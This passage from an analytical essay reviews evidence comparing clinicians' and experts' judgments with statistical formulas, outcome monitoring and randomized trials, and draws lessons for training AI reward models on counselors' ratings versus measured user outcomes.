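|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scales | 0.46 |
| Goldberg rule | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
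| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, which is only about 19% for the rule and 8% for the typical psychologist. In one of the seven samples, the typical psychologist did better than the rule, with a correlation of 0.43 against 0.39. Both were compared with diagnoses that other clinicians had made, rather than with what later happened to the patients.

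### Where the psychologists lost accuracy

Goldberg's data also show why the psychologists fell short. A standard equation splits a judge's accuracy, $r$, into parts:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the scales, 0.46. $G$ measures how well the psychologist's usual weighting agrees with the best one, and averaged 0.68. $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum can reproduce the psychologist's own ratings, and averaged 0.77. $R_s$ drops when a psychologist rates similar profiles differently on different days. $C$ captures any correct insight that a weighted sum would miss, and averaged 0.08.

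Multiplying these figures gives a rough account of the lost accuracy. Imperfect weights reduce the best possible accuracy from 0.46 to 0.31, and inconsistency reduces it further, to 0.24. The psychologists also noticed something the formula did not capture, and this insight adds back about 0.05, for a total of 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The gain is about a third of the 0.15 they lost through imperfect weights.

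The intermediate figure of 0.31 matters for AI training. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's ratings, without using any diagnoses, and then let the sum make the predictions. On average these copies were slightly more accurate than the psychologists themselves, because a formula has no tired afternoons. A reward model trained on counselors' ratings is a copy of the same sort. It could therefore forecast somewhat better than the typical counselor behind it, especially if it learns from many of them. (Averaging the 29 psychologists raised accuracy to 0.35, and copying that average brought no further gain.)

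But a model that imitates experts keeps the weights they give to each piece of evidence. Goldberg raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.46 only by fitting the weights to the actual diagnoses. A modern reward model is far more flexible than a weighted sum, so it might also retain some of the counselors' insight.

Goldberg's scoring left out another common source of error, the neglect of base rates. Suppose 10 of every 100 clients will return to the hospital. Someone who predicts "no return" for everybody is right 90 times. A counselor who flags 6 of the 10, but also 20 of the other 90, is right only 76 times. A formula built on past records starts from the 10% rate and adjusts it only as far as those records justify. The counselor's list may still be more useful if a missed relapse is much worse than an unnecessary phone call, so the choice of score also matters.

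### How often formulas win, and by how much

Grove and colleagues published the largest review in 2000, four years after Grove and Meehl described its main results. The review covers 136 studies of health and human behavior, with 617 comparisons. It excludes studies in which the clinician and the formula made predictions about different people, or in which the formula had information that the clinician lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula.

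Formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The reviewers had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the 8 studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formulas.

Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%, but the gain in accuracy depends on how accurate the clinician is. They converted every result to a common scale and counted a lead of at least 0.1 as a "clear" win. If the clinician is right 50% of the time, a lead of 0.1 means that the formula is right 60% of the time and still wrong 40% of the time. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, the same lead brings the formula to about 95%. For correlations, a lead of 0.1 is the difference between 0.50 and 0.57.

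A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues looked only at mental health practitioners, the experts closest to the counselor in the debt example. It drew 92 comparisons from 67 studies. In the strictest sample, of 48 comparisons, formulas were 13% more accurate than clinicians. In Recht's breakdown of those 48, 52% favored formulas, 38% were about even and 10% favored clinicians. The 13% figure is again ambiguous. If a clinician is right 60% of the time, the formula could be right about 68% of the time (a relative gain) or 73% (added percentage points).

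*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 25 samples of job applicants and students. The experts judging them often knew the job and the organization well.

| What the experts and formulas predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
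| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap for job performance as an improvement of more than 50%, since 0.44 is 1.57 times 0.28. On Grove's scale the same gap is only about 0.18. The size of the formulas' advantage therefore depends heavily on how a review expresses it, and also on how well the formulas predict results for new people. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas lost their lead for two of the five kinds of result, though the experts did not overtake them. In one small sample of 38 students, faculty ratings did far better than the formula (0.74 to 0.54).

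### Crude weights, and an argument that the contest is rigged

Burgess gave each factor one point, and the Goldberg rule gives every scale a weight of plus or minus one. In work from the 1970s, Dawes showed that such crude weights do nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. Facts that predict the same outcome tend to occur together, so most ways of adding them up rank people in nearly the same order. Grove and Meehl note that even randomly chosen weights do remarkably well. In the 136 studies, fitted weights still did somewhat better than plain sums.

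More complex methods may not add much either. *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome* compared many models for predicting the results of online therapy, and suggests that clinics might save money by using traditional statistics.

This suggests that a company could easily build a formula by asking counselors to list what makes a reply helpful and giving each item a point. But equal weights work only if the counselors are right about whether each item helps or hurts. Anyone could guess that a long criminal record predicts trouble on parole. It is much less obvious whether a chatbot helps a user by disagreeing with him, and if the counselors get that wrong, the formula will score disagreement in the wrong direction.

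Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, once people agree to score predictions by their average. Take 100 users whose records look identical, 70 of whom will make peace with their families. A forecaster gives each one a probability $p$ of making peace and pays a penalty equal to the squared error. If everyone gets the same $p$, the average penalty is

$$0.7\,(p-1)^2 + 0.3\,p^2$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.7$, the group's actual rate, where it equals 0.21. Suppose a counselor gives half of the users 0.9 and the other half 0.5, based on hunches that carry no information. Her forecasts also average 0.7, but her penalty is 0.25. Recht shows that, whatever the penalty, the best forecast for people with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. A method that counts past outcomes estimates that frequency directly. Recht calls this "metrical determinism"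 because the choice of measure already determines which method is best.

The argument holds only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, predictions are scored by averages, and the future resembles the past. Meehl himself considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that formulas go wrong when the data are missing or uninformative, and become less accurate as the population changes.

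The proof also covers less than the studies do, because it assumes that both sides have the same information. The counselors in 1943 had an interview and an eight-page form that the equation lacked, yet they predicted less accurately than the equation did from two numbers. They must have used the extra material badly, or it must have been worth very little, and only experiments could have established that.

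### Broken legs, diagnoses and suicide

Meehl gave the standard example of what a formula misses. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An actuarial table still gives 90%, while anyone who has seen the cast would put the chance close to zero. In the debt example, the brother might mention in passing that his sister lost her job in March. A counselor could then see that demanding $2,000 tonight is pointless, but a formula with no entry for jobs could not take the job loss into account.

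People who are free to overrule a formula can also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists treating people for self-injury predicted which patients would stop. They were right 63% of the time and a machine-learning model 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it, though with only about 130 patients the study could have missed a modest benefit. The study also found no sign that therapists were more accurate when they felt more confident, so their confidence may be a poor guide to when they should overrule a model.

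Clinicians can use a broken-leg fact to improve on the formula's prediction only if they recognize it and the formula has no access to it. They have less of this advantage when the evidence is a transcript, because a language model can also read the remark about the lost job. Recht similarly observes that the range of machine-readable information in medical records keeps growing.

Doctors diagnosing physical illness do better against statistical rules. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons covering 13 medical conditions. They counted missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, whereas a single accuracy figure combines them. In 36 of the comparisons, rules and doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in 9 of those 36 the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in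 8 comparisons and fewer in only 2, and in those 2 it raised more false alarms. Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect where doctors and rules set the cutoff for a diagnosis, not how well they could tell sick patients from healthy ones.

Sometimes experts and statistical models both predict poorly. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists and a machine-learning model predicted whether patients' symptoms would go into remission. The researchers scored both by the chance of ranking a patient who went into remission above one who did not, so random guessing would score 0.50. The psychiatrists scored 0.58 and the model 0.59. Seeing the model's predictions did not help the psychiatrists, and those with 15 years of experience did no better than residents with four. Both the psychiatrists and the model did better at predicting how patients would function in daily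 life, scoring about 0.76 when one group of participants was excluded.

Suicide is the hardest case because it is rare and people who intend it may hide it. No test, interview technique or biological marker has proved accurate enough to tell which individual will die by suicide in the near future. Even a good test would produce mostly false alarms because the base rate is so low. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 people will die by suicide in the coming year, and that a test catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging only one in ten of the rest. It will flag 10,070 people, more than 99% of whom would not have died by suicide. A forecast that no one will die by suicide would be 99.9% accurate, but it would identify none of the 100 people who will.

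For AI training, this is at least as strong an argument against using outcomes as against using experts. A developer who waits for suicides to appear in follow-up data will learn very slowly from a terrible signal. A counselor can mark down a reply that describes suicide methods even without knowing which users are in danger.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of expert intuition, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied its successes, among firefighters for example. In a 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers get plenty of feedback on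 events that are too irregular to learn. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence does not prove that the conditions hold.

Goldberg had described a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who judges over the telephone how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist occasionally hears what happened to a caller, but not often or reliably enough to learn much from this feedback.

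A counselor who rates transcripts for an AI company is in a worse position. She gives the brother's conversation 2 out of 7 and opens the next one. After a thousand transcripts she may have become quick and consistent without ever finding out whether a conversation she rated 2 turned out badly. Her years with clients gave her some feedback, though therapists often fail to notice when a client is getting worse. She can learn from transcripts how users react before the conversation ends, for instance that a blunt correction makes many of them stop replying. Her intuition about those reactions deserves more trust than her intuition about how a family is doing three weeks later.

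A formula would suit this job fairly well by Recht's conditions. The transcript is text, so a formula and a counselor can work from exactly the same material. A survey can reduce the result to a few categories, and training depends on averages over very many conversations. Writing the reply, however, is the sort of open-ended task that Meehl left to clinicians.

The old studies also suggest a way to divide the work between experts and formulas. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it, and Goldberg wanted experts to look for new cues. A developer could therefore ask the counselor whether reply A shames the sister, whether it asks for her side, and whether the user seems calmer at the end, rather than ask for one overall forecast. A formula would then weigh the counselor's answers, much as Wittman's scale weighed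 psychiatric impressions.

However, most of this evidence concerns predictions of how people will fare, not of what a reply will change. Grove and Meehl answer a version of this objection by arguing that anyone who chooses a treatment relies on a prediction of what it will do, as does a therapist deciding whether to stay silent or challenge a patient. Their logic is sound, but their examples do not test it. Wittman's scale predicted which patients would improve after electroshock, but not which of them would have improved without it.

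A fitted formula also needs observed outcomes, because its weights are estimated from them. The studies are therefore, if anything, a reason for a company to follow up on outcomes rather than a way to avoid doing so. Grove and Meehl thought a clinic could check a formula developed elsewhere by keeping a tally over a few hundred cases. Such checks are uncommon even in psychiatry. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers build many models to predict how patients will respond to treatment but rarely test them in a new setting.

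A company would have to repeat the check more often than a clinic does, because training changes a chat model's replies to score higher on the formula, whereas a prisoner in 1928 could not change the facts of his life to raise his count. A formula that predicted outcomes well for last year's replies may fail on the new ones.

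## Following clients after counseling: what therapists expected and what happened

A therapist who sees a client every week has more information than a counselor who reads one transcript, because she hears what the client did after the last session and can ask about it. Researchers have tested whether this helps therapists predict which clients will end up worse. They asked therapists for predictions during treatment and checked them after it ended.

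### Three warnings for 550 clients

Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) reported the best-known test in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*. For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees and half experienced professionals, predicted after every session whether the client would leave treatment worse off than at the start. They also judged whether the client was already worse off. They knew that their predictions would be compared with a formula's and that about 8% of clients usually get worse.

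The researchers measured outcomes with the OQ-45, a questionnaire that the psychologist Michael Lambert helped develop. Clients report how often each of 45 statements, such as "I feel blue", applied to them in the past week. Scores run from 0 to 180, higher scores are worse, and a rise of at least 14 points counts as deterioration. Lambert's *Presidential address* (2007) reports that the therapists predicted that three of their 550 clients would deteriorate. Forty did, including one of those three.

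Lambert's *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015) reports that a trainee made that one correct prediction. The professionals, who averaged ten years of practice after their doctorates, identified no one. The therapists named three of 550 clients, or about 0.5%, but the article misprints this share as .01%. *Clinicians' prediction and recall of therapeutic interventions* (Castonguay, Janis and colleagues, 2017) and *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) repeat the error.

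The therapists identified 1 of the 40 clients who got worse, a sensitivity of 2.5%. They were still right about 509 of the 550 clients, because they also correctly predicted that 508 would not get worse. Predicting that nobody would get worse would have been correct for 510.

The formula compares a client's questionnaire scores during treatment with those of earlier clients who started at a similar level. Hannan and colleagues report that it flagged 85% of the clients who got worse by their third session and all of them by the end. By then the formula had been given nearly all of the scores that define the outcome, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. Lambert reports that it flagged 77% during the three weeks of the contest, with "numerous" false alarms. He also gives typical figures from six studies of such formulas, which allow a rough comparison.

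| Who or what makes the prediction | Worsening clients caught | Warnings that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 therapists | 2.5% | 1 of 3 | 92.5% |
| "Nobody gets worse" | 0% | No warnings | 92.7% |
| The formula, typical figures | 88% | About 20% | About 80% |

The formula has the lowest overall accuracy. In a clinic where 8 of 100 clients will deteriorate, these figures imply that it would issue about 35 warnings, catching 7 of the 8 but warning unnecessarily in 28 cases. That many unnecessary warnings is acceptable if a warning only makes a therapist look again, but not if it ends the treatment.

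The comparison was also less even than Meehl would have liked, because the therapists did not see the questionnaire scores, while the formula used earlier scores on the same questionnaire that later determined who had deteriorated. Some of the 40 cases may also have been due to measurement error. Thresholds like the 14-point one are usually set so that measurement error alone makes about 2.5% of unchanged clients appear to deteriorate.

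Asking a yes-or-no question may also have hidden some of what the therapists knew. Even clients the formula flags have only about a 20% chance of deteriorating, so a therapist trying to be right about each client should answer "no" almost every time. The therapists had correctly noted that 16 clients were worse off at a session than when they began therapy, and Lambert observes that their forecasts would have been much better if they had treated those judgments as predictions. A developer who wants counselors to spot rare harms should therefore ask them to rank conversations by risk or give a probability.

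### What therapists notice

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, used case notes from a university counseling center to test whether therapists recognize that a client has already gotten worse, which should be easier than predicting it. They read the notes therapists wrote after 70 sessions. Before each session, the client's OQ-45 score had risen by at least 14 points since the first visit. Therapists recorded a deterioration in 15 of the notes, no change in 6 and an improvement in 2. Another 6 notes included the score without comment, and 41 had nothing about the client's progress.

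Perhaps a busy therapist can't be expected to remember how someone felt two months earlier, so Hatfield and colleagues also looked at 41 cases in which the score had jumped by at least 30 points between two consecutive sessions. Therapists had recorded a deterioration in their notes in only 13 of them. A therapist may notice a change and not write it down. But when the researchers asked a separate group of psychologists how they know that a client is getting worse, 32 of the 36 who gave usable answers mentioned worsening symptoms, which most of the notes had left out.

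Studies of other groups have found similar results. *Predicting Youth Treatment Failure* (Salisbury, 2014) compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's for children and adolescents in community mental health care. The clinicians did not predict a single treatment failure, and the formula was significantly more accurate. *Feedback tools in psychotherapy*, by the psychologist Tim Kaiser (2025), describes a German database of more than 20,000 patients in which both patients and therapists judged the results of therapy. When patients reported improvement, therapists almost always agreed, but they recognized the decline in only 2% of the more than 1,000 patients who reported getting worse.

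Therapists do better when the outcome is common. In the Swedish trial of treatment for self-injury, about half of the patients stopped injuring themselves. The clinicians showed modest skill in predicting who would stop. They were right for 63% of patients, while predicting that everyone would stop would have been right for 49%. They correctly identified 74% of the patients who stopped and 52% of those who did not. Yet they expected 98% of patients to improve overall, and *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* had to drop a planned analysis of who would improve or deteriorate, partly because so few predictions differed.

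Therapists can also predict their own behavior. After the third session, Castonguay and colleagues asked seven therapists which techniques they would use with each of 30 clients, and the predictions were generally accurate. The sample is tiny, and predicting what you will do in a conversation is a different task from predicting how the conversation will affect someone else.

Therapists' optimism probably explains part of the failure. Lambert's *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (2016) reports that therapists believe about 85% of their clients improve, whereas measurements show that two-thirds improve in clinical trials and about one-third in routine care. Clients add to the problem by hiding their negative reactions during sessions. A counselor rating an AI's transcript may be less optimistic, because her own reputation isn't at stake in the conversation.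 But if a user hid his reaction from the AI, she won't see it in the transcript either.

### A questionnaire before every session

Many clinics now use routine outcome monitoring to catch what therapists miss. The client fills in a short questionnaire before each session, a program compares the score with an expected course of recovery, and the therapist gets an alert if the client falls too far behind.

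A client's expected course is based on earlier clients' scores. For one version, Lambert's team sorted 11,492 patients into 50 groups by their starting score, then used a statistical model to estimate each group's typical recovery curve and the spread around it. The therapist gets a red alert if a new client's score is worse than a boundary meant to mark off the worst 10% of similar clients at that session, and a yellow alert if the score falls in the next 5%.

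Suppose a client starts at 81, about the average for outpatient clinics, and similar clients usually drop to 72 by the fifth session. If this client scores 98 at that session, the alert is red (the 72 and 98 are invented). The therapist may have thought, perhaps correctly, that the fifth session went well.

A simple model is enough for the curve. Spielmans, Masters and Lambert (2006), in *A comparison of rational versus empirical methods*, compared curves fitted to data with rules clinicians had devised for reading the same scores. The two methods identified about the same share of bad outcomes, although the clinicians' rules were less accurate overall. In *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome*, ordinary regression using weekly symptom scores reached about 78% accuracy by the fourth week for 6,695 patients in online therapy. That figure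 gives equal weight to two groups, the patients who did well and those who did not.

A measurement can also reveal something that nobody has mentioned in conversation. De Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed patients at a Dutch clinic that assessed symptoms every three months. One therapist learned from the assessment that a patient had injured himself, which the two had never discussed in therapy.

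However, a questionnaire covers only what its designers put in it. *Deterioration in mental health*, based on patients' own accounts, argues that symptom scores miss essential parts of getting worse, including feeling overwhelmingly depleted and having trouble functioning in daily life. A company that trained a chatbot on symptom scores alone would miss these problems too.

### Whether alerts help

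A therapist who receives an alert still has to work out what to change. Lambert describes a therapist whose client, a student about to marry, kept asking for his opinion of wedding gowns. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then the system flagged her, and her answers to a second questionnaire indicated problems with social support. He realized that she could not ask her mother about gowns because her parents disapproved of the groom and used every such conversation to raise doubts. He suggested a session with the parents.

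Such stories don't prove that alerts work, since clients who are doing badly often recover anyway. Trials therefore give therapists alerts about some clients and not others, usually at random and with the same therapists treating both groups. In five early trials, clients who went off track worsened by about 10 points before the first alert. Those whose therapists received no alert then recovered most of that loss and ended treatment slightly worse off than they began. A clinic that looked only at clients with alerts would also have credited the system with the recovery that happens without them.

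Among off-track clients in these five trials, 20% deteriorated without therapist alerts and 15% with them. Results were better when therapists also received support tools, meaning the second questionnaire and a list of suggested responses. In Shimokawa and colleagues' pooled analysis of six trials, which Lambert summarizes, alerts with support tools reduced deterioration from 20.1% to 5.5% and raised the share of clients with a good outcome from 22.3% to 55.5%. The feedback made little difference for clients who were already doing well.

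There are reasons to discount these figures. All six trials came from Lambert's own group, five of them from one university counseling center, and only four assigned clients at random. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire and its software. In his list of 12 trials, which includes six later ones, the effects for off-track clients range from 0.12 to 0.75 standard deviations, and one Dutch trial had mixed results.

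Larger reviews have found much smaller benefits from feedback. A 2016 Cochrane review by Tony Kendrick and colleagues pooled trials in adults with common mental health problems and found an average effect on symptoms of 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The effect for off-track clients was 0.22. In 2021, Kim de Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies and found an effect of 0.15 overall and 0.17 for off-track clients, along with somewhat fewer dropouts. Among outpatients, 0.15 standard deviations is less than four points on the OQ-45, while a reliable change for one person is 14 points. Kaiser notes that feedback in these studies worked much better when it came with support tools.

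Averages like these can hide an effect on the few clients who would otherwise get worse. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* concludes that alerts reduce the number of clients who deteriorate or fail to respond, rather than improving results for everyone. But the largest reductions in deterioration come from the early trials, so the size of this benefit in an ordinary clinic is unclear. Bad news also isn't always useful to a therapist, and *In Psychotherapy With Severe Patients Discouraging News May Be Worse* (Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano) raises the possibility that it can do harm when patients are severely ill.

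The results may be modest partly because therapists sometimes fail to act on the feedback. The therapists de Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed did not always adjust treatment when they saw the scores. Training an AI model on the scores would remove this obstacle, because training changes the model even if nobody looks at them. But it would also remove the therapist, who can work out what is behind a score, for example that the client's mother is the source of the trouble.

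### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Clients' belief that counseling helped them is not a reliable substitute for a comparison group. The most famous example is a delinquency-prevention project that the physician Richard Clarke Cabot founded in the 1930s in two cities near Boston. The staff paired boys with similar characteristics, such as age, family background and apparent risk of delinquency, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. The main analyses cover 253 pairs.

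The help began in 1939 and lasted about five years on average. Counselors visited each family about twice a month. More than half of the boys received tutoring, over 100 received medical or psychiatric care, and a quarter went to summer camp. The boys in the control group only provided information about themselves.

In a 1953 evaluation, Hans-Lukas Teuber and Edwin Powers reported that counselors believed about two-thirds of the boys had substantially benefited, and that more than half of the boys said the project had helped them. But court records showed that the treated boys had gotten into trouble about as often as the untreated boys.

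The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men some 30 years after the project ended and published the results in 1978. Two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the program had helped them. Some remembered their counselors very fondly and thought they would have ended up in crime without their help.

When McCord compared the treated men with the control group, however, she found no measure on which the program had clearly helped. About as many treated men as untreated men had criminal convictions, but among those with a record, 78% of the treated men had committed a second offense, against 67% of the untreated men. Treated men also did worse on measures of alcoholism, serious mental illness, stress-related disease, job status and satisfaction with work, and those who had died tended to have died younger.

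A survey asking these men whether the counseling had helped them would have given the program a high reward even three decades later. The men knew how their lives had gone, but not how they would have gone without a counselor. Any follow-up that asks users how much a conversation helped has the same weakness. Developers can avoid this by asking about users' present lives, such as whether they have a job or are on speaking terms with a sister, and comparing the answers with those of a similar group that got a different reply.

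Critics have questioned how much harm the study demonstrates. McCord compared the groups on dozens of measures, and even if the program had no effect, about three of every 60 comparisons would pass a significance test by chance. Only a little over half of the men returned the questionnaire, so results such as those for job satisfaction rest on the men who replied. The finding about early deaths did not hold over a longer period. Brandon Welsh and colleagues followed nearly all of the men until 72 years after the program and reported in 2019 that the two groups did not differ in mortality.

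In McCord's later analyses, the harm was concentrated among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, perhaps because they encouraged one another to misbehave. But the coin toss did not decide who went to camp, and the counselors may have sent the boys who worried them most. The safest conclusion is that five years of well-liked help did not have the benefits that the counselors and the men believed it had, and may have done some harm.

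### Debriefing after trauma

In trials of a much shorter treatment, psychological debriefing, approval also did not match effect. A counselor meets people soon after a traumatic event, often only once, and takes them through what happened, what they thought and how they felt. The counselor also explains which reactions are normal. The method spread widely in the 1980s and 1990s because people thought it would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and many who received it were grateful.

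In one of the larger trials, Rhonda Small and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,041 women in Melbourne who had given birth by cesarean section, forceps or vacuum extraction to either a debriefing session with a midwife or usual care. More than 90% of the debriefed women called the session helpful. Six months later, 17% of them were depressed, compared with 14% of those who had received usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of the benefit the women reported.

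Jonathan Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned patients with burns to receive debriefing or no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. But the debriefed patients had worse burns and more symptoms to begin with. Some of the gap therefore reflects chance differences between the groups, which are a real risk with only about 100 patients.

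A third trial suggests that debriefing might harm people who are very distressed at first. Richard Mayou and colleagues (2000) followed up with people three years after road accidents. Those who had been very distressed at first had usually recovered if they weren't debriefed, but tended to remain distressed if they were. People with mild early symptoms did well either way. A Cochrane review of the available trials by Suzanna Rose and colleagues (2002) found no evidence that a single session prevents PTSD, and recommended ending compulsory debriefing.

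A chatbot trained on immediate ratings could easily learn to debrief people after accidents. Expert ratings might not have prevented this in 1990, when many professionals believed in debriefing. A counselor who knew the trials would now rate such a conversation lower, so measuring outcomes improved expert judgment in this case.

### What helpers said and what followed

The trials above compare whole programs, but training an AI requires evidence about which replies help. A few studies have linked what helpers said to how people fared, using records that look much like those an AI company would have.

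Brian Mishara and colleagues (2007) had observers listen silently to 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis lines. For 1,431 crisis calls, they related the helper's behavior to changes in the caller during the call. Callers tended to end in a better state when helpers showed empathy and respect, were supportive, and worked with them to solve the problem. Active listening, such as restating what the caller has said, is standard in helpers' training, but it was not related to better results, so a counselor who gave points for it would not have been picking out the calls that ended better.

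These outcomes were measured at the end of the call, so nobody learned how the callers were doing the next week. The observers who judged the callers also heard the helpers, and a warm helper may have made the caller seem calmer than he was.

Michael Ewbank and colleagues (2020) studied therapy conducted by typed messages, on a much larger scale. They trained a model to sort therapists' statements into 24 categories, then applied it to about 90,000 sessions with more than 17,000 patients in England. Patients were more likely to improve when therapists used more of the techniques for changing thoughts and behavior that define cognitive behavioral therapy. Praise from the therapist was also associated with better results, and talk unrelated to the therapy with worse ones. Patients reported their outcomes on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety, which are similar to what a company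 could collect by survey.

The result for praise shows how such data can mislead. Therapists praise clients who have done their homework and feel better, so improvement can cause praise. Suppose praise has no effect, 50 of 100 clients are improving, and therapists praise 40 of those 50 but only 20 of the rest. Then 40 of the 60 praised clients are improving (67%), compared with 10 of the 40 unpraised ones (25%). A reward model trained on these invented records would score praise highly even though it had no effect.

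The same error can also hide a benefit. Crisis workers may listen longest to the callers in the worst state, which would make active listening look useless even if it helps. So we cannot conclude from Mishara's result that helpers should stop listening, or from Ewbank's that they should praise more.

An analyst can reduce these problems by comparing clients who had the same score just before a session, or by checking whether a technique used in early sessions predicts change in later ones. Neither step accounts for differences that only the therapist could see, such as a client's tone or willingness to try something. Twenty-four kinds of statement are too many to test in every combination, but an analyst can use correlations from records of 90,000 sessions to help choose which few to assign at random.

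## Experts forecasting the results of experiments

Before a company randomly assigns two kinds of reply, it can ask counselors which kind will do more good. Social scientists have collected many forecasts of this sort. Experts read descriptions of several interventions and predict how much each will change people's behavior, and a randomized experiment then measures the actual changes. This is the test of expert judgment closest to a rater's task, because the experts predict the effect of an intervention rather than how a person will fare, which is what most experts in the older studies predicted.

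A forecaster can rank two messages correctly but misjudge the size of their effects, or get the sizes roughly right but the order wrong. Suppose message A raises vaccination by 2 percentage points and message B by 1. A forecaster who predicts 20 and 10 overstates both effects tenfold but still picks the better message. Another who predicts 1 and 2 is off by only a point on each, but picks the worse message. A preference label in RLHF records only which reply is better, so the first forecaster would supply the correct label. Size matters when a developer has to weigh the benefit against something else, such as a safety score. A forecaster's confidence matters if the developer wants to know which labels to trust.

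### Pressing two keys for ten minutes

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed "a" and "b" for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. The instructions had 18 versions, which differed in one paragraph. Some promised a cent or ten cents per 100 points, some promised a donation to charity, and some compared the worker with other people. The 208 academics, who included economists and psychologists, saw the results of three versions and predicted the average score for each of the other 15.

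The average forecast of the 208 academics had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 93 points, about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and 96% of them did worse than the average forecast. Averaging helps because it cancels the errors that differ from one expert to the next. DellaVigna and Pope found that averaging five forecasts cut the error to 114 points, nearly three-quarters of the improvement from averaging all 208, so a developer would not need 208 raters to get most of the benefit.

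Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the versions as well as the academics did, but judged the sizes less accurately, partly because many of them guessed too low for every version. A typical forecaster's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. Averaging the forecasts within each group raised the correlation to 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the online workers. If forecasts and results roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4 means ordering a random pair of versions correctly about 64% of the time, and 0.83 means about 82%. For preference labels, pooling several raters' judgments may matter more than hiring eminent raters.

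Academic rank, citations, field and published work on the topic did not make the academics more accurate. Accuracy on one version of the task predicted accuracy on the others, especially among non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used this, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15%. A company could likewise test its raters on experiments whose results it already knows.

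A simple rule predicted the scores about as well as the typical academic did. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, drew straight lines between the three results that the academics had seen to predict the others, as if people cared only about pay. The academics had overestimated how much psychology would affect the scores. For example, they expected a two-week delay in payment to lower the score by 71 points, but the actual drop was 25.

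### Gym visits and vaccination messages

A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues) tested 54 four-week programs, designed by 30 scientists, to get 61,293 members of a gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programs raised weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues) tested 22 flu-shot reminders sent to Walmart customers. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested eight text messages about COVID boosters on 3.66 million pharmacy patients.

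The table shows how well outside forecasters and some of the designers predicted the results. The gym figures come from the paper's text, as quoted in Shaywitz (2022), *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*. The flu figures come from Collins (2022), *Megastudy scepticism*.

| Experiment | Forecasters | Correlation with measured effects | Predicted size |
|---|---|---|---|
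| Gym visits | Practitioners, professors and laypeople | No robust correlation | 9.1 times too optimistic |
| Flu shots | Scientists who designed the messages | None | About 25% too low |
| Flu shots | Laypeople | 0.6 | About right |
| COVID boosters | 163 behavioral scientists | 0.24 | 2 to 7 times too high |
| COVID boosters | 199 laypeople | −0.01 | 6 to 21 times too high |

Bowen reports that practitioners from behavioral science companies expected the average gym program to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. A forecast of no added visits for every program would have been far more accurate, but it is useless as a preference label because it rates all the programs equally.

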